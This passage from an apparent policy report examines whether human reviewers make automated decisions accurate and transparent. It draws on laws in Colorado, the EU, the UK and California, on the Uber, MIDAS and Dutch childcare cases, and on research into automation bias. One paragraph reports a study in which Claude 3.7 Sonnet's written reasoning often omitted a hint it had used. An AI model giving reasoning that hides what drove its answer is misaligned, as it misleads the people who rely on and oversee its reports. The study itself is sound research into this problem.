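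The phrase "commercially reasonable" offers the easiest way to avoid the duty, because an organisation with many complaints and few staff could say that review costs too much. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules clarifying the duty. The act also exempts many health-care organisations and insurers, advertising, and software that only summarises or organises information for a human. It also exempts activities relating to fraud prevention technology, which could exclude programs like Michigan's MIDAS, depending on how the courts read the exception.

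The act replaces a 2024 Colorado law that never took effect. That law also gave people notice, correction of their data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. According to GLACIS (2026), a compliance company, the legislature dropped a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, mandatory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. Discrimination is still illegal under Colorado's other laws, but this act does not require organisations to look for it in their systems. Colorado has thus removed much of its institutional oversight, meaning control of a system as a whole, and kept the review of single cases. If a system wrongly refuses 500 people and only 20 ask for a review, the act guarantees a review to at most those 20.

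Executive Order 14365 had singled out Colorado's earlier law as excessive and directed the Department of Justice to set up an AI litigation task force. Elon Musk's company xAI also challenged the law in court. According to the National Law Review, xAI and the state's attorney general jointly asked a federal court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed on 27 April 2026. The new act made many of xAI's claims moot by removing the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of the case.

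### Systems designed for oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system.

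Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In general, neither article requires a human to approve each decision.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd with a database, the act goes further and bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule seems to suit cases like the wrongful arrest in Detroit. But EU or national law can set it aside for police, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

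Providers can avoid the high-risk duties for some systems on the list by showing that the system does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, so it could not cover software that scores welfare claimants by their personal histories.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

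Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, analyse this unusual attempt to put a concept from psychology into a statute. They argue that the act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with the causes of the bias, which lie in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the agency decides how many claims the official must process in a month.

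Laux and Ruschemeier also see problems with enforcement. Suppose our official signs a wrong refusal after reading a page about automation bias in the manual. The provider has made awareness possible, and it would be hard to prove that the official was unaware of the bias or to tell whether it caused this mistake. Whether awareness protects people from the bias at all has to be tested in experiments. They question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness. They also propose that the technical standards companies will use to show compliance should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

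### What "meaningful" means

Under the GDPR and the UK act, human involvement can exempt a decision from the special rules. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, work similarly. This gives organisations an incentive to add human involvement as cheaply as they can, so regulators need a way to tell real involvement from token involvement.

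The European guidelines require that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision considers all the relevant data, and they do not accept a token gesture. In recruitment, the ICO expects real human involvement for rejected candidates too, and it does not count the work of managers and psychologists who helped to design the scoring model. California's privacy regulations require the human to know how to interpret the output, to analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision.

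Colorado uses its test to define a proper review, not to decide whether the act applies. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and know enough about the system, including its limitations and the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also "not default to the system output". This condition addresses automation bias more directly than the AI Act does, because it concerns what reviewers do rather than what they are aware of.

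The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". According to Crick (2026) in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee thought that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. The committee's view is not law. Its report makes 20 formal recommendations to the government, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026).

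The table shows how these tests apply to the official with 58 seconds and no time to open the file. Some of the laws would not govern a welfare agency, but the table shows the results as if they did.

| Test | Result for the official |
|---|---|
| European guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | Fails, because the official has not considered the relevant data. The agency would probably need a law that authorises automated decisions. |
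| UK GDPR and ICO guidance | Probably fails. The agency may usually carry on, but it owes claimants the four safeguards. |
| Canada's directive | Passes, if the signature counts as making the final decision. |
| California's SB 947 | Fails, because the official has found nothing to corroborate the output. |
| California's privacy regulations | Fails, because the official has analysed only the output. |
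| Colorado's act | The act applies despite the signature. A refused claimant can ask for a proper review, which the signature was not. |
| AI Act | Doubtful. The official can override the system, but the agency has given little of the necessary support. |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Fails. The official is poorly informed and saw the software's answer first. |

More time would change most of these results. At 15 minutes a claim, the agency would need 16 officials instead of one. Even then, the committee might object that officials who see the word "refuse" before they open a file have not formed an independent view. The agency could hide the proposal until the official had reached a conclusion, but it would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save.

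It's hard to check from outside whether an official meets such a test. The rate at which the official agrees with the software can be misleading. The software in the example is right in 95% of cases, so a perfect official would accept 9,500 proposals a month and override 500. An official who overrode 500 at random would have the same agreement rate. An auditor would have to look at which proposals the official rejected and what evidence the official had read. An agreement rate of 100% over many months is more revealing, because it means the official accepted every mistake the software made.

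Influence is just as hard to prove, because it happens in the official's head. Colorado's act therefore lets the attorney general set presumptions about when an output has materially influenced a decision. If the law presumed that a score influenced any decision-maker who saw it, claimants would not have to prove what the official was thinking. Organisations would also have a reason not to show staff any scores they don't need.

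### The cases against Uber and Ola

The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes the largest European penalty for leaving such decisions to software. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation could become permanent. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

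The investigation began after 171 French drivers complained to France's data protection regulator through a human rights organisation. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The authority examined events between 2018 and 2022 and found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. In August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000, the second-largest ever under European privacy law according to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026). Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, and the courts have not yet given a final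 ruling.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already examined Uber's use of human reviewers in April 2023, when it ruled on a claim by drivers whom Uber had removed from its app over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court rejected the argument because Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court applied the rules on automated decisions to the use of fraud scores and earnings profiles in allocating rides. It ordered Ola to give drivers information about these scores and profiles.

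The Uber ruling matters because it made the company prove that its human review was real. Drivers can't see how long an employee in another country spent on their case, or whether that employee opened the file. If they had to prove that the review wasn't real, they would nearly always lose. The company has the records and can produce them if the review took place. California's SB 947 also puts the burden of proof on the employer, but does so by statute.

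Penalties and enforcement vary widely among these laws. SB 947 sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation for employers, and the state can also seek punitive damages in court. At $500 each, it would take nearly two million violations to match Uber's fine. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 organisations will generally get 60 days to fix a violation before any lawsuit. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

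In Europe, the drivers waited years for a result, and a company with lawyers can prolong the wait. The European Data Protection Board has chosen recruitment as the topic of its coordinated action in 2027, which will direct national regulators' attention to job applicants, many of whom never learn that software scored them.

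## How well a reviewer catches a system's mistakes

An official can have the training, authority and time that these laws require and still approve the software's mistakes. That would undermine all four benefits lawmakers expect from human review. An official who can't tell a wrong output from a right one will give claimants mistaken reasons, pass on biased scores, sign unlawful refusals and let the same fault through five hundred times. Green concluded in 2022 that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require. Later studies provide considerable support for his conclusion, but breast cancer screening is an important exception.

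### Four steps to a correction

To correct an error, the official has to notice that a proposal may be wrong, investigate it, judge what the right answer is, and override the software. If any step fails, the error remains, so an official who succeeds at each step four times out of five will correct only 41% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Errors are hard to notice when they are rare. Radiologists in breast screening read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. At the welfare agency, 19 out of 20 proposals are right, so the official has more reason each day to trust the next proposal.

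The software also affects what the official notices. One of the two kinds of automation bias is the error of *omission*, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. When it failed to point out an event, they often missed the event too, and they did worse at monitoring than participants who had no such computer.

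Time pressure mainly affects the second step. At 15 minutes a file, one official can check at most 640 of the month's 10,000 claims, which leaves no time to look at the others. To find all 500 errors, the official would have to choose those 640 files almost perfectly.

The second kind of automation bias, *commission*, is an error of judgment in which people accept a wrong output despite having evidence against it. In the flight experiment, participants followed recommendations that contradicted both their training and instruments that were always right. Specialists do this too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion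 was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell less, from 82% to 46%.

Judgment may also weaken through lack of practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced software to spot polyps. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

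Finally, an official who knows that the software's proposal is wrong may sign it anyway, because overriding it means taking the blame alone if the decision turns out badly, rather than being able to blame the software. An agency makes this more likely if it demands written reasons for overrides but not for approvals, or if it judges staff by how many claims they clear.

People also make the opposite mistake of trusting a system too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research by Agarwal and colleagues in which people discounted AI advice that was right. An official determined not to be a rubber stamp may overturn sound proposals, which far outnumber bad ones.

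### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong. Let *c* be the share of wrong outputs that the official corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the official wrongly overturns. Review removes errors equal to *e* × *c* of all decisions and adds errors equal to (1 − *e*) × *f*. The total falls only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

At the welfare agency, *e* is 5%. Suppose the official catches 40% of the wrong proposals and overturns 3% of the correct ones. The official then fixes 200 of the 500 errors but spoils 285 of the 9,500 correct proposals, so the agency ends up with 585 wrong decisions instead of 500. To break even, the official could overturn at most about 2.1% of the correct proposals. The agency could not detect this problem from the agreement rate, because the official's 485 overrides are close to the 500 that a perfect official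 would make.

The condition gets harder to meet as the software gets more accurate, because *c* divided by *f* must be greater than the number of right outputs for every wrong one. At an error rate of 5%, the official must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong proposal as a right one, and at 1%, more than 99 times as likely.

| Software's error rate | How many times likelier the official must be to overturn a wrong output than a right one | Largest share of right outputs the official can overturn, if the official catches 40% of errors |
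|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.04% |

If the vendor cut the error rate to 1% and the official reviewed decisions as before, the official would fix 40 errors and add 297. The agency would make 357 wrong decisions, down from 585, but it would make only 100 without the official. In practice the official's performance would probably change too, since the errors that remain in better software may be harder or easier to spot.

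The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Wrongly refusing someone their rent money is usually worse than paying someone too much. Suppose the official's 200 corrections all restore benefits to people entitled to them, and the 285 new errors are all overpayments. Review is then worthwhile if the agency considers an overpayment less than 70% as bad as a wrongful refusal. Laws that require a human only for refusals, like those on health insurance in California and Arizona, make review more like this case, because the reviewer can only turn a refusal into an approval.

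### What the meta-analyses found

Hundreds of experiments have compared people, AI systems and the two together. Meta-analyses pool the results using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A value of 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect.

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that the result depended on which partner was stronger. When the human was better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks where people created something showed gains. *Confirmation bias* (2025)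 reports that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction for the newest experiments, from 2022 and 2023.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, is a meta-analysis that updates itself. AI agents find new experiments on generative AI, extract the numbers and recalculate the averages. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

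The second figure is less reliable than the first. Most experiments never tested the AI alone, so the figure is based on 171 results from 54 experiments, which varied widely. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the figure shrank to −0.20. The averages also combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, whereas a welfare agency needs to know whether a person will correct a wrong decision.

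Which figure matters to a lawmaker depends on how the agency made decisions before. If an agency gives software to officials who used to work without it, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and the results are encouraging. If the agency already has software that outperforms its officials and the law adds an official to check it, the evidence suggests that accuracy will fall on average.

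Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Humanwashing* that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. This goes beyond the data, because a person working with an excellent model may do worse than the model alone and still do better than they would with a mediocre one.

*Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did not outperform the AI alone on three difficult tasks. The study tested unusual cases that the system's training did not cover, where people might be expected to be most useful.

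In the 2026 analysis, results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, and people recruited through online crowdwork sites gained less from AI than others did. Trained staff with a well-planned share of the work might therefore do better than average. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these patterns don't establish causes, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

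### Reviewing a language model's answers

A language model's advice can be harder to check than a score because it can contain fluent arguments for wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who received sound advice.

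All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, so the usual remedy of training reviewers did not fully protect them from bad advice. The trial was small, though, and it compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done with no advice.

Investigating a wrong answer can make a reviewer more confident in it. *Confirmation bias* describes two studies in which people assessed a model's answers, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. In the second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

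The same paper reanalysed data from earlier research that had been more optimistic about human oversight. It found that people had probably done well there because they had information that the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models are given more data. A welfare official can still have this advantage, because telephoning a claimant can reveal facts that are not in the model's data.

### A risk score in Dane County

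In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail first. The county introduced the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula converts the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, commissioners saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly selected half of hearings.

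*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. Commissioners made the same decision as the software 70% of the time when they had not seen its recommendation and 76% of the time when they had, so they were not simply approving whatever it recommended. When the two disagreed, the software was usually harsher. In the hearings where commissioners did not see the recommendation, the software would have recommended cash bail for 195 people whom the commissioner released on a signature, and the reverse happened in 89 cases.

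It is difficult to find out who was right, because when a commissioner demands cash from someone, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released on a signature. The random selection partly solves this problem. Both halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble, so if commissioners release more of these people in one half, they must be demanding unnecessary bail from correspondingly fewer. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in error rates between the halves without knowing either rate. They found that seeing the score did not significantly change commissioners' accuracy.

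No court let the software decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate the range in which its performance would have fallen. Even so, they could show that it would have demanded unnecessary bail significantly more often than the commissioners did. Whether it would have been worse overall depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against releasing someone who is then arrested again. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the commissioners were clearly preferable if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. With less weight on unnecessary bail, the comparison was inconclusive, and no weighting that they tried favoured the software. They also gave the same information to Llama 3, a 2024 language model much weaker than today's, and it too was harsher than the commissioners.

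Here, a commissioner's review spared people from bail that the software would have imposed, but a commissioner without the software would have done just as well. A human in the loop may therefore look like a successful safeguard when the problem is that the agency bought a poor tool.

In the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that the score did change decisions. Among people with a risk score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners who saw the score released 45% on a signature, compared with 58% when they did not see it. Yet 28% of people in the half with scores were later involved in new criminal activity, against 27% in the other half, which is no real difference. They suspect that the tool was bad at telling high risks from low ones in Dane County. They also estimate that the type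 of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of people, so even a perfect score could not have achieved much.

*Man and machine* (2026), however, reviews several studies in which algorithms predicted misconduct better than judges did. In one of them, Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct, and that replacing their decisions with an algorithm's where they make these mistakes would improve results. Whether replacing all human decisions would improve results depended on policy preferences. The Dane County findings therefore show that human decisions can be better than a particular tool's, but not that judges are good at prediction.

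### Fraud findings in Michigan

The 93% error rate for Michigan's MIDAS system comes from an early review of 22,427 cases, which the Associated Press (2017) reported. The state's final figures are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The unemployment agency re-examined 40,195 fraud findings that software alone had made and reversed 85% of them. It also re-examined 22,589 cases in which the software had raised the suspicion and then passed the case to an investigator, and reversed 44% of them.

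The lower rate doesn't prove that investigators prevented errors, because the cases weren't assigned at random. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the claimant was owed the money. In most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

Even if investigators did cause the improvement, it would be weak evidence of how well people can review accurate software. When 85% of accusations are false, almost any review helps. An official who decided every accusation by coin toss would cut the share of wrong outcomes from 85% to 50%.

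Nearly 10,000 unsound findings got past the investigators. These cases involved both staff work and contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so the investigators did more than sign off on them. Partway through its review, the agency had re-examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of those reversals to a single practice, averaging people's wages over a whole quarter.

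Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining six. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. The agency spreads this over all 13 weeks and concludes that she earned $500 each week, so she appears to have hidden wages while claiming benefits. An investigator who checks the arithmetic will find it correct, because the mistake is in the agency's own rule. The US Department of Labor later disallowed that rule.

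The 72% may overstate how many people were innocent. Employers often failed to provide the weekly figures the agency asked for, and the agency then reversed the finding by default. But the breakdown still shows that case-by-case review is limited, because a reviewer who applies the same faulty rule as the software will confirm its errors. In a further 15% of the reversals, the agency managed to reach the claimant and learned something new, so an investigator could have found those errors.

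The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting software make fraud findings by itself in August 2015. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, some of whom had lost their homes (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and software can work well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening, and half of the women in the trial had this standard reading. For the other half, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.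 The software also supported the radiologists while they read, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. It also reports that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The type of cancer matters because a screening programme can raise its detection rate by finding growths that would never have caused harm.

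Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (The Lancet, January 2026). Screening with the software caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly got the all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups. In terms of the error condition, the radiologists caught more cancers without raising more false alarms. Cancers that came to light between screenings were 12% less common in the group with the software, but chance could explain that difference.

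These results and the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists can both be true if radiologists are easily misled but the software rarely misleads them. The experiment planted errors to see what happens when the software is wrong, while the trial measured the overall result with software that was usually right.

The radiologists in the trial also had advantages that a welfare official lacks. They are specialists who read many mammograms, and they can learn from their mistakes because further tests show whether a woman they called back has cancer, and cancers they missed often come to light later. The screening programme used the software to decide where a second reader would be most useful, rather than just having a person sign off on each output. This spared radiologists much routine reading and gave the riskiest images the most attention.

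This division of work depends on the quality of the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in a retrospective study, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under the trial's rule, the other 12.9% would have gone to a single reader. Of the cancers that appeared between screenings, only 45% had received the top score.

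MASAI had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that Google's screening software, working alone on 115,973 mammograms from the British health service, detected 54.1% of cancers over a follow-up of 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It also raised slightly more false alarms. When the researchers tried the software at 12 sites, however, the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the threshold for flagging a case. A radiologist who reads one image at a time might never have noticed that shift.

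Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided automation bias at the first reading by hiding the software's results from the radiologists. Two of them read each mammogram as usual, and the software acted as a third reader. If its score passed a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading.

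A welfare agency could copy the division of work more easily than the feedback. A missed cancer is usually found eventually, but if a person is wrongly refused a benefit and doesn't appeal, the agency may have no record of the mistake, and the official who signed the refusal will go on believing it was right.

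## Whether a human decision-maker makes automated decisions more transparent

Even an official who misses most of the software's mistakes might help claimants find out why the agency refused them. A claimant or a judge can ask the official for reasons and press for more if the answer is vague, which they can't do with a score. An official who has to sign a refusal, and perhaps defend it later, has good reason to find out what it is based on. If the software's proposed decision makes no sense, the official can demand an explanation from the vendor, with more leverage than any single claimant has, and then put it in words the claimant understands. Two of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list for humans in the loop, giving reasons and helping people deal with the system, depend on the official being able to get and give such explanations.

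A claimant may want to know whether software was used in the decision, how it works in general, or why it treated their claim as it did. An official can easily answer the first question if the agency allows it. The second concerns the system's data, weights and error rate. The provider and the agency's technical staff know about these, but an official won't learn them by looking at thousands of the system's proposals. A claimant who wants to challenge a refusal mostly needs an answer to the third question, which is the hardest for the official to answer.

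An official can sometimes make a decision transparent without being able to explain the software behind it. Suppose the software proposes refusing a claim, and the official opens the file and finds that the claimant's income is above the limit. "Your income is too high" is then an honest and complete reason, even if the official has no idea how the software reached its result. But this works only if the official has examined the claim afresh and the file contains the facts needed to decide it. If the software predicts that someone will misreport their income next year, the official has no fact in the file to point to. The official's reasons for a decision also don't explain why the agency picked that claim for checking.

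### From the score to the letter

Suppose the agency's software gives each claim a risk score and recommends refusing any claim that scores above 25. Two facts on the claimant's record, a second part-time job and a recent change of address, affect the score only in combination.

| Facts on the claimant's record | Score | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | Grant |
| Second job only | 10 | Grant |
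| Change of address only | 10 | Grant |
| Both | 50 | Refuse |

Anyone could read these rules off the table. In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) contrasts simple models like this one, whose steps a person can trace, with models too complex to follow. Developers explain the complex ones with "post-hoc" methods, which estimate from the outside what drove a result. Douglas warns that these methods only approximate the model's workings and may be inaccurate or inconsistent.

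An explanation can mislead even when the calculation is exact. Shapley values, a common post-hoc method, divide a score among the inputs by averaging what each input adds over every order in which they could be added. For example, a second job and a change of address might together add 40 points to a claimant's score, though neither adds anything alone. Whichever fact is added second gets all 40 points, so each averages 20. The official's screen then shows "second job: +20, change of address: +20", and the official could wrongly conclude that either fact alone raises the score.

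The official will probably conclude that, without the second job, the claim would have scored 30 and the software would still have proposed a refusal. In fact, the claim would have scored 10. If the agency's record of the second job is wrong, correcting it would win the claimant the benefit, but the official may well advise that a correction would make no difference.

Many officials see much less than this. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS reports that the system presented its results in ways that made it hard to tell whether they were accurate or relevant to the person. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides.

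An official who is shown none of the software's grounds for a refusal still has to write a letter explaining it. Most files contain something that looks like a reason, such as a late form or a gap in work history, and the official may choose one in good faith. If the official cites a late form, but the software did not use the form's date and the official would have signed the refusal even if the form had been on time, the claimant may spend the whole appeal proving that it was on time, without addressing the real cause of the refusal. That could be worse than receiving no reason, because a court would see a decision that appears to have one.

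An official who decided without software at least had access to the real grounds for the decision, though people gave made-up reasons then too.

Software that writes its own reasons has a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the right answer to test questions. When the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models have replaced that one, but an official who copies a model's reasoning into a letter still needs some evidence that the reasoning reflects what produced the result.

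### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and reclaims any excess later. In 2013 it began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check.

The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model in 2020. Its report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describes how the model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model gave each new application a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with these examples on several dozen indicators, including the distance between home and nursery and whether the applicant was Dutch. Every month, the 100 highest-scoring applications went to officials for manual checks.

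The applications most likely to end badly for the parents therefore had a human in the loop. The official could approve the application, hold up payment or ask for documents. But the tax authority told the regulator in writing that these officials did not know why the system had selected a case. They could see the application and knew it had a high score, but they did not know which indicators had produced the score.

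Parents knew even less. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), nobody told them that an algorithm had selected their application. When they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, they often got no answer. They could lose the entire benefit over a missing signature or a late payment of their own share of the costs. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some families lost their homes. If someone labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them pay in instalments.

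The scandal became public in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the government resigned the following month. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The government promised at least €30,000 to everyone the tax authority had wrongly accused of fraud.

Even the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had difficulty finding out what the system did. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Almost two years later, the head of the benefits department admitted that this reply had been partly wrong and partly incomplete. The regulator eventually found the use of nationality in the model unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority's handling of nationality data led to a fine of €2.75 million,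 according to the Dutch IT news site Computable.

Amnesty International calls the model a black box, which it was for the officials, but the tax authority had more information than it gave them. Training the model produced a scorecard that listed the indicators and the points for each, and the regulator obtained eight such scorecards, dating from 2016 to 2019. The tax authority could therefore have shown officials which indicators had raised a score. A law that required a person to check each suspicious application, without requiring that person to see the scorecard, would not have made the decisions more transparent.

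Transparency about the model would not have prevented the whole scandal. Amnesty International presents the model as a small but neglected part of it, alongside harsh repayment rules and investigations that officials started by hand, without a risk score. In one of these, a warning about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. A visible scorecard would also not have helped a parent who lost everything over a missing signature. But it could have shown officials years earlier that nationality was affecting the selection, and it would have given parents evidence for a discrimination claim.

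### What explanations do for reviewers

Experiments cast doubt on the obvious remedy of showing officials the grounds for a score. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked understood it well enough to predict its output more accurately, but they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

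In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues studied people who were about as accurate as the AI system advising them. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

The same can happen to professionals. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, some with recommendations from a machine learning system. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices were significantly less accurate.

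*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found a similar result in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Reviewers may therefore benefit more from something they can check than from a well-written explanation, although checking can also backfire, as online research did in *Confirmation bias*.

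An explanation that makes people more trusting can still improve an agency's results. In the earlier example, the official caught 40% of the software's 500 errors and overturned 3% of its 9,500 correct proposals, which left 585 wrong decisions a month. Suppose explanations make the official agree with the software more often, catching only 30% of the errors but overturning only 1% of the correct proposals. The official then fixes 150 errors and adds 95, so the total falls to 445, even though 50 more of the software's errors get past the official each month. An agency that measured only overall accuracy might not notice that its safeguard had become weaker.

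The EDPS adds that explanations usually clarify routine cases, while people most need to know when a case is beyond what the system can handle reliably. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed model seem legitimate.

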